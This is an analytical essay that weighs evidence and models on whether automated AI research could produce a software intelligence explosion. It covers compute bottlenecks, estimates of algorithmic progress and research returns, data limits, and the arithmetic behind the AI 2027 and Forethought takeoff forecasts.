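Whitfill and Wu consider the results qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 estimate is an exception. It is below 1, although not by a statistically clear margin, and corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and a ceiling of roughly 325 with equal weights. Whether the baseline has a ceiling therefore depends on how they calculate the price of compute.

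Another problem is that companies may have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to its price. They learned during this period that larger models worked much better, and investors gave them far more money. If chips became cheaper at the same time, the calculation would attribute the whole increase to the lower price and overstate σ. The version with local wages is meant to address this kind of problem, but wages in London or San Francisco may also have risen because of the AI boom.

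Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two versions. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. A forecaster can't resolve this by averaging the two values of σ, because they come from different assumptions about how large researchers' experiments need to be.

### Davidson's case against an early bottleneck

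Sceptics who lack a good estimate for AI research often borrow one from manufacturing. Davidson quotes an argument by Epoch AI that uses a σ of 0.7 for American factories, from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Other economic estimates he has heard of put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, with ceilings from about 2 to 100.

He thinks these numbers are a poor guide to AI research, partly because the studies compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by only about a factor of two. In the formula, doubling labour raises the pace 1.33-fold at ρ = −1, 1.40-fold at −0.2 and 1.41-fold at 0. A study would need extremely accurate data to distinguish −0.2 from 0, yet with 100,000 times the labour, the pace rises 20-fold at −0.2 and 316-fold at 0. This is a good reason to distrust the borrowed values, but the true ρ could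 be lower as well as higher.

Davidson has a better reason to expect a higher ρ. Economists who study longer periods tend to find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, and in 2003 Charles Jones suggested why. A factory with twice as many workers can't use them well at first, but over time people invent production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson argues that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But over the long periods that economists study, capital usually grew along with labour, so they have no record of labour growing 1,000-fold while capital stayed fixed. The AI researchers would also need compute to test new methods.

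The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not faster or smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland in which the median guess was a roughly sixfold speed-up if all staff matched their company's best. That is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, so if the guess is right and the company's compute stays the same, ρ must be higher or the formula is wrong. Better researchers may learn more from each experiment, as if they had more compute. The formula can include this effect only if the forecaster raises K as well as L.

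Davidson's most important argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run both copies and experiments, at least for experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs grow. At ρ = −0.2 with 1,000 times the labour, a tenfold gain in software efficiency would raise the pace from 10.4 to 104 if it applied to both inputs, but only to 15 if it applied to labour alone.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software explosion is impossible when σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is below 1, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that exception fairly implausible. But their result assumes that experiment compute is fixed. If better software reduced the compute needed for each experiment and each copy at the same rate, labour and compute would stay in proportion, and whether an explosion occurs would no longer depend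 on σ.

Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are those near the size of the largest models. If each one uses 1% of a year's compute, the laboratory can still run only 100 a year, whatever algorithms it uses. Some algorithms also help only at large scale, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) mentions.

Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of compute. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

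The past decade is evidence against a very strict limit, but it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Larger training runs may have helped researchers discover improvements that nobody could have found at a smaller scale. If so, growth in compute kept algorithmic progress going even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, and that help would stop in a software-only explosion. Whitfill and Wu can't test this with their data, because they assume that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

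A discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that a company could get around the problem by aiming for a smaller final model, perhaps one trained with 10^25 FLOP, and running many experiments close to that size. The final model would use about a thousand times less training compute than it otherwise could, which one participant equates to losing just over four years of algorithmic progress. Another participant asks whether researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models like GPT-2, which may have been too weak to learn the skill. The strategy works only if the smaller model is good enough to show the abilities that researchers want to improve.

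Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He can't believe that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress by less than a factor of 10, and he doubts that the limit is below 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on the many ways to economise on experiments, most of which have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The laboratory in the first example had a limit of 25 before it shrank its tests, which shows how much the ceiling can depend on details that nobody has measured. Davidson still says that a sceptic could reasonably accept a low ceiling.

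Finally, he argues that a company needs only one good route to better AI. If training experiments need too much compute, copies could improve the software that lets a model use tools, or produce better training data. These alternatives make a complete halt in progress less likely. But testing new tools and generating data also take compute, though less than training experiments do, and the improvements that need the least compute may run out quickly.

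Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, the value seems to matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, a year's worth of progress takes about 12 days at ρ = 0 and five weeks at ρ = −0.2. Both are very fast, but a threefold difference is large when predicting how long a takeoff would last.

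Despite these bottlenecks, he gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware. In a Forethought paper a few months later, he and Tom Houlden gave a probability of about 60% to a much less dramatic outcome, in which an explosion fits more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

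### The slow company

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question with a thought experiment, without estimating σ. They compare three companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed | All as good as the world's best 100 |
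| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one year as 50. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He argues that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress by at least a similar factor, and his best guess is about 20.

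The constant-elasticity formula shows why the second step doesn't follow from the first. If we leave out quality and use Greenblatt's own parallel penalties, labour changes by a factor of roughly 160 in each direction. At ρ = 0, progress becomes 13 times slower in SlowCorp and 13 times faster in AutomatedCorp. At ρ = −0.2, it becomes 23 times slower or about 7 times faster. At ρ = −1, it becomes 80 times slower, but at most twice as fast. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve almost nothing could therefore still believe in a very strict compute bottleneck.

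Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this possibility with a wheat farm. Cutting the farm's water to a hundredth would ruin the harvest, but multiplying it by 100 would add little, because the farmer had already chosen a sensible amount. They doubt that the inputs to AI research are so well balanced. The compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and research has progressed throughout. They also imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and who could wrongly convince themselves that thinking faster wouldn't help.

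The growth since AlexNet is evidence against a bottleneck that appears as soon as the mix of inputs changes. But that growth took more than a decade, which gave researchers time to adapt their methods, and it mainly shows that more compute was useful. The AutomatedCorp argument depends on the opposite, that far more labour is useful with the same compute. The point about human intuition in the aliens example is fair, but it isn't evidence on whether today's laboratories are short of labour or of experiments.

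According to Astral Codex Ten, the *AI 2027* team asked working researchers a similar question, about how much faster research would go with many AI helpers and no additional compute, and most said it would go somewhat faster. Scott Alexander thinks such modest gains would compound into an explosion. But "somewhat faster" is compatible with every row of the formula's table, including the one where research can never go more than twice as fast.

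A better test would be for a company to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover after several months. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to estimate σ. Forethought argues that AI companies already have the data to settle such questions and should publish it.

### The time a training run takes

A company can have plenty of compute and still have to wait for results. Training is a long series of steps, and each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. More chips can make each step faster or let it process more text, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-4.5 lasted 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a human would experience that wait as 12 to 23 years.

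Greenblatt and Lifland deliberately exclude this problem from their thought experiment. AutomatedCorp has 50 years, so it could train one model for five years on 50,000 chips. A real company would have to do the same computation in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which might not be possible.

Companies can shorten their training runs, and faster software progress gives them a reason to. A longer run uses more computation but starts with older algorithms. If chips are fixed and software efficiency doubles every d days, the run length that gives the most effective compute by any given date is d/ln 2, or about 1.44d. With a doubling every eight months, the best length is nearly a year. If progress becomes ten times as fast, efficiency doubles every 24 days and the best length falls to 35 days.

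The shorter run uses only a tenth as much computation. At the faster rate of progress, better software makes up for this in about 80 days. So the length of training runs would delay an explosion by some months but probably wouldn't prevent it, as long as the company can keep all its chips busy on such short runs. Many improvements don't have to wait for a new model, including more efficient ways to run the current one and better tools for it.

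Market pressure has already kept some runs short. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have put more compute into GPT-5, but that this would have taken longer and the company probably didn't want to wait.

Smaller experiments take time too, which the formula ignores. Suppose doubling software efficiency requires 20 tests, each of which depends on the one before and takes at least a day. The doubling then takes at least 20 days. If human researchers would have needed a year, the speed-up can't exceed about 18, even where the formula gives a ceiling of 32.

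Copies could shorten such a chain by preparing for several results at once. If a test has three possible outcomes, the laboratory can run all three follow-up tests alongside it and use only the one that matches the actual outcome. This finishes two steps in the time of one but takes four tests instead of two, so it uses twice as much of the compute the laboratory is already short of.

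## Estimating algorithmic progress and its feedback

Labour and experiments matter in a takeoff forecast because they lead to better algorithms. Forecasters measure this algorithmic progress by the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP matches one that took 3 × 10^25 a year earlier, training has become three times as efficient. Estimates of the actual yearly gain range from about 2-fold to 60-fold, partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

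### How researchers measure it

The best-known estimate is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) compared how well hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. They attributed any improvement that model size and training data could not explain to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold reduction a year.

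That estimate is now partly out of date because it stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a great deal from later phases, in which models practise solving problems. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models also cost more to run.

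Newer estimates therefore use benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and compares each model's score with the logarithm of its training compute. Its main method assumes that better software shifts the whole line relating score to compute upwards. This gives about sixfold algorithmic progress a year, but the range runs from 1 to 50, so the estimate is very uncertain. Much of the uncertainty arises because companies no longer publish how much compute they use.

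*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also lists an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold a year for all phases of training together. The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold a year, come from a December 2025 estimate by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's estimate is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an older model falls.

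| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 7.6 months | 27 |
| Benchmark scores | 6 | 4.6 months | 216 |
| All phases of training | 10 | 3.6 months | 1,000 |
| Catching up, low estimate | 16 | 3.0 months | 4,100 |
| Catching up, high estimate | 60 | 2.0 months | 216,000 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that agree, with halving times of 6 to 8 months: the pretraining estimate, a guess by Dario Amodei, and a calculation from the falling prices of open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pretraining estimate is about training a model and the price calculation is about running a finished one.

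### Catching up and moving ahead

Part of the saving in catch-up progress comes from copying the leader. Suppose a company trains a record-breaking model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a 25-fold saving. If the saving came largely from copying the answers of the first company's model, that company can't use the same method to build a model as good as one trained with 25 times more compute, because there is no better model to copy.

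Catch-up progress still matters in a takeoff, because a company that can reproduce an ability in a smaller model can run more copies of that model. But the copies also have to become more capable. That requires frontier progress, which means getting better results from the largest amount of compute the company has.

Catching up with an older model isn't always fast, either. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the training time needed to match GPT-2's quality of text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate is far below MIRI's range, perhaps because predicting text leaves less room for shortcuts than scoring well on a benchmark.

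### The feedback condition

Whether progress feeds on itself depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find. The usual equation for software efficiency, A, is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here L is research labour, λ is the parallel penalty, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same staff make progress half as fast once software is four times as efficient.

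When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of copies. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

The same ratio appears when people do the research. Suppose the number of researchers, L, doubles every year and software efficiency, A, improves at a steady rate. That rate stays steady only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. Forecasters can therefore estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

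If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. After ten doublings, A is 1,024 times its starting level, and 1,024^0.1 is 2, so software is improving twice as fast as at the start. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and the growth rate halves over the same ten doublings.

Forecasters would call the first case an explosion and the second a fizzle, but the two look similar for a long time. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 7.5 months in the explosion and 14 in the fizzle.

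The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how quickly. The table shows how much longer or shorter each doubling is than the one before.

| r | With no parallel penalty (λ = 1) | With λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 20% longer |
| 1 | The same | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7% shorter |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 24% shorter |

The examples in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) use the column without a penalty. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year before slowing down. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement in leading systems, though that improvement also includes gains from more and better chips.

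If r stayed above 1 forever, the equation would produce infinite progress in a finite time (about 15 months in the r = 1.2 case). Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this can happen only if the time needed for each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a week, progress can become extremely fast but never infinite.

### Estimates of r

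In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, measuring research input by the number of researchers or a similar quantity. Forethought collects the central estimates.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

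Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, the closest of these to modern AI, where the range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. It also mentions an early Epoch AI analysis suggesting that r is at least as high for language models.

The figure for image recognition covers only training efficiency. Forethought reasons that better ways of using a trained model multiply the gain, perhaps doubling r, and that new abilities which efficiency doesn't measure might double it again. This gives a range of 1 to 4 as its best guess for r. It then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and researchers in a software explosion would not.

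The adjustments are judgements, and together they matter more than the measurements. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the final range is centred exactly on 1. So the best-known estimate in favour of a software explosion doesn't by itself make one more likely than not. Forethought still considers an explosion fairly likely even with a fixed stock of chips, though it isn't confident either way.

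The estimate of r also depends heavily on the choice of progress measure. If research effort triples each year, threefold annual progress gives an r of 1, tenfold gives 2.1 and 60-fold gives 3.7. A forecaster who uses catch-up progress in this calculation could easily predict an explosion that frontier progress wouldn't support.

### Why history cannot separate labour from compute

AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips in the same years, so it is hard to tell which of the two improved the algorithms. Suppose each year staff doubled, experiment compute quadrupled, and software efficiency tripled. A forecaster who credits all the progress to staff would get an r of ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

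If staff and compute instead contributed equally, total research input grew 2.8-fold a year (the square root of 2 × 4), and the return on the combined input is about 1.06. In a software explosion with fixed chips, only the labour half would grow, so the relevant return is 0.53. This implies a clear slowdown, whereas the earlier assumption implies rapid acceleration from the same historical data.

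If better algorithms also reduced the compute needed per experiment at the same rate, labour and effective compute would both grow and the figure would return to 1.06. This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower and experiments still need as much compute, the return on extra labour falls further as the number of copies grows.

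More years of the same data won't help much to separate the effects of staff and compute as long as companies keep expanding both together. Researchers need cases in which one grew without the other. As an easier substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Gains that appear only in large models

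Most estimates also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by changing one component of a small language model at a time. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same result without each improvement.

Most of the improvements tested saved less than half of the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

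Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the missing progress to the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers alone improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352.

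Developers also learned from the 2022 Chinchilla study to balance model size against the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this was worth a factor of 3.7 at the same scale, and the remaining improvements a factor of 2.6. All the improvements together come to a factor of about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that total comes from the two changes whose value depends on scale.

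The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating far beyond that size. LSTMs might also do better at large sizes if researchers spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers. Ho and colleagues had found only negligible gains that grow with scale in their historical data, but a controlled comparison of two designs is better evidence on this point than a collection of models that differ in many ways at once.

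Progress of this kind would partly stop if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same modern design on ever more compute. Although the company invents nothing, its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. They show no improvement when compared with a plain transformer, and the 63% would disappear if the company's stock of chips were fixed.

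Scale dependence also makes good ideas hard to recognise in small experiments. Suppose a new design is only as efficient as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^24 FLOP it would need 1/64 as much compute as the old design, but a researcher who tested it only at 10^18 would see no benefit and probably discard it.

This could be a serious problem for thousands of AI researchers who share a limited supply of chips, since each would have little compute for experiments. James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the problem in Forethought's November 2026 podcast in connection with transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by a researcher at the University of Chicago, gives the worry some support. It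 reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

Researchers can learn more by testing a new design at several sizes and looking for a trend. In the invented example, tests at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would show advantages of 1, 2 and 4, and together would use about 1/9,000 of the final run's compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could look for such trends systematically. The method fails if the advantage appears suddenly at a larger size, or if the new design is worse than the old one in every test they have enough compute to run.

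Cunningham and colleagues reply more generally that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building ever larger models and paid them to look for such algorithms. If compute stopped growing, they argue, researchers would look for ways to get more out of the same amount, as academics with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such improvements exist.

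A fixed stock of chips may also be large. By the time AI can do all the research, a leading company would have far more compute than today's researchers, and it might not yet have found the algorithms that work best at that scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support an argument for or against a software explosion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise finds the net effect unclear, because some earlier forecasts ignored scale dependence but also underestimated how fast software was improving.

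### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking what happens when a company's AI gets slightly better. Progress sustains its own acceleration, in their sense, if it keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. In their simplest calibration, this requires

return to research × response of research to ability × response of ability to algorithms > 1

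They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, they estimate that doubling training efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. The middle factor, how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity, is the least certain, so they calculate how large it would have to be for one doubling of efficiency to produce the next. They get about 15% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again.

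Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff have estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the loop seems to be getting stronger.

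An average may not show such a change. If Claude had given no help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim this happened, but their average is consistent with it.

The return to research matters just as much. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort still triples each year, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so even the average of 9% would exceed it. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimated return can be far off if a forecaster updates one growth rate without the other.

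The calculation also treats research as a single activity, although AI may speed up some parts much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient and leaves the other unchanged, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until the lagging part improves.

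Tests by METR suggest that AI agents run out of easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than people's did. However, the simple calculation leaves out the revenue that more capable AI brings in. That revenue pays for chips and data, which could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone would not.

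Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger if we accept the fourfold productivity gain. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. With those figures over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

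Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI can do research alone. In OpenAI's internal records for the first seven months of 2026, models completed without help about 80% of the research tasks that would take a person around 15 minutes. Based on benchmark scores, he would expect GPT-5.6 Sol to have the same success rate on tasks that take about four hours, 16 times as long. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but doubts that this explains the whole gap.

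The gap is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme by itself. It is weaker evidence about whether the loop could become self-sustaining later, because that depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. An AI that needs help every 15 minutes adds little beyond what its human supervisors have time to use, and could add far more once it no longer needs them. Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually. He thinks diminishing returns would still prevent runaway improvement unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough, but he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

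*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research in a single "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. The speed of progress doesn't show whether the number is above 1, because a company could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also make rapid progress below it, for instance by buying more chips.

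### The data bottleneck

The equation for r has no term for data, yet better data may account for much of what researchers count as better algorithms. If so, AI copies that think quickly but can't obtain new data might make much less progress than the equation predicts. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the dispute.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that much of the necessary training data doesn't exist. AI research involves many skills that people learn from experience and never write down, such as managing a huge computing cluster or judging which projects deserve more time. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects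 delays like these to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Developers can also build simulated tasks for AI to practise on, but building good ones takes experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes such tasks for leading AI companies. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at inventing attacks, and few such people are available to hire. He warns that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

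Davidson answers that AI can become able to learn from less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more practice. He expects automated researchers to find a similarly efficient learning method by working on mathematics, code and other digital tasks where AI can produce and check its own examples. If the method works across many such fields, he thinks a small amount of human data might be enough to confirm that it works elsewhere. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data they still need.

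The comparison with people is weaker than it seems, because a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent more than 15 years learning to see, move and predict what others will do. The example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long AI researchers would need to discover it. Better learning also can't replace facts that nobody has recorded yet, which is Reed's main point.

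Still, AI research is one of the easier fields to get data in. An AI company owns its code, experiment logs and chips, its experts work in the same building, and every experiment produces more data. A data shortage therefore seems less likely to stop AI from improving its own algorithms than from mastering jobs elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in one version of their model, in which AI becomes much better at AI research and other easily checked work while its broader abilities and economic effects lag.

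### How far software can improve

No program can keep getting more efficient forever on the same chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. Some limits are easy to calculate. For example, if code already uses 50% of a chip's peak speed, better programming can at most double its speed. The limit on how efficiently an AI could learn is much harder to find.

The human brain is a rough benchmark for training efficiency. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 6 × 10^23 in its first 20 years. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP would use about 1,600 times as much. If that model had the same abilities as a 20-year-old person, training efficiency would have to double 10 or 11 times to match the person's. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and the comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before it started to learn.

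There is no strong reason to think the brain is close to the limit. Forethought argues that humans are probably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, so the first AI able to replace researchers could still have a lot of room to improve. Others have tried to find the limit using the Chinchilla formulas, which predict a model's performance from its size and training data. One estimate implies that the ideal brain would be as small as a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman doubts this estimate, according to the notes for the Forethought podcast, and with good reason, since researchers fitted the formulas to models very unlike such a brain.

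How far software is from its limit determines how much difference a high r can make. Suppose software can improve only about 1,000-fold, or ten doublings, and the first doubling takes a month. At a constant pace, all ten would take ten months. With λ at 0.6, they would take about 7.5 months if r stayed at 1.2 and just under 4 if it stayed at 3. But r would probably fall before software reached the limit, so the last few doublings would take longer.

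## Running the calculation and testing its sensitivity

To calculate the dates in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years human researchers would need to go from one milestone to the next with no AI help and no extra chips. They then divide those years by a progress multiplier that rises along the way.

| Step | Human-only years (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Median calendar time | Median date of arrival (80% interval) |
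|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

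All the dates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed.

### How 19 years become four months

At the start of the second step the multiplier is 25, so a year of human-only progress takes about 15 days. Halfway through, after 9.5 human-only years, the multiplier has reached 79 and a year's progress takes less than 5 days. By the end it takes a day and a half. Since the multiplier grows exponentially with progress, the total is

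19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(250/25) = 0.30 years

or a little under four months. The same formula turns the 95 years of the last step into 0.16 years, or two months.

The first half of the work takes three quarters of the four months because the multiplier is still low. The starting multiplier therefore affects the total time more than the final one does. Halving the starting multiplier to 12.5 lengthens the step to nearly six months, while halving the final multiplier to 125 lengthens it to four and a half months.

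The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that building an automated version of the company's median researcher takes 10 years of human-only research, and that getting from there to a superhuman AI researcher takes another 5, which makes total research 1.5 times as large. By definition the next step is twice as large, so total research has to grow by 1.5 squared, or 2.25-fold, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If the second step took 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years, and the calendar time would be 11 months.

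The multiplier of 25 also depends on small judgements. To estimate the effect of 30-fold speed, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that they could work at 60% of their normal pace with a tenth of their compute. The forecasters lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. If they had kept 60%, a similar extrapolation would have given about 14, and the multiplier would have been about 50.

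The intervals in the table are very wide, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million years is probably too high. But the intervals are too narrow in one respect, because the simulation treats the multipliers as exactly known, which the forecasters list as a limitation. The 80% interval for the calendar time of the second step runs up to 56 years, which looks like a slip. By the formula above, 380 human-only years would take only about 6 calendar years, which fits the table's date of 2034 much better.

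The three median times add up to nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder. The median total is longer than the sum of the medians because a slow step can add decades, while a fast one can save only a few months.

Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch were more cautious about the second step. Three of them gave a median of 11.5 human-only years, fewer than the 19 in *AI 2027*, but predicted that the step would take a full calendar year instead of four months. They seem to have expected much smaller speed-ups.

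### Simulating the feedback

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought starts at full automation, with 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed, and has no later milestones. It follows software progress on a fixed stock of chips. They run it many times, varying three main inputs.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
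| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 tenfold gains in efficiency | not stated |

As software approaches its limit, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden express the results in years of recent AI progress.

| Progress from software alone | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
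|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

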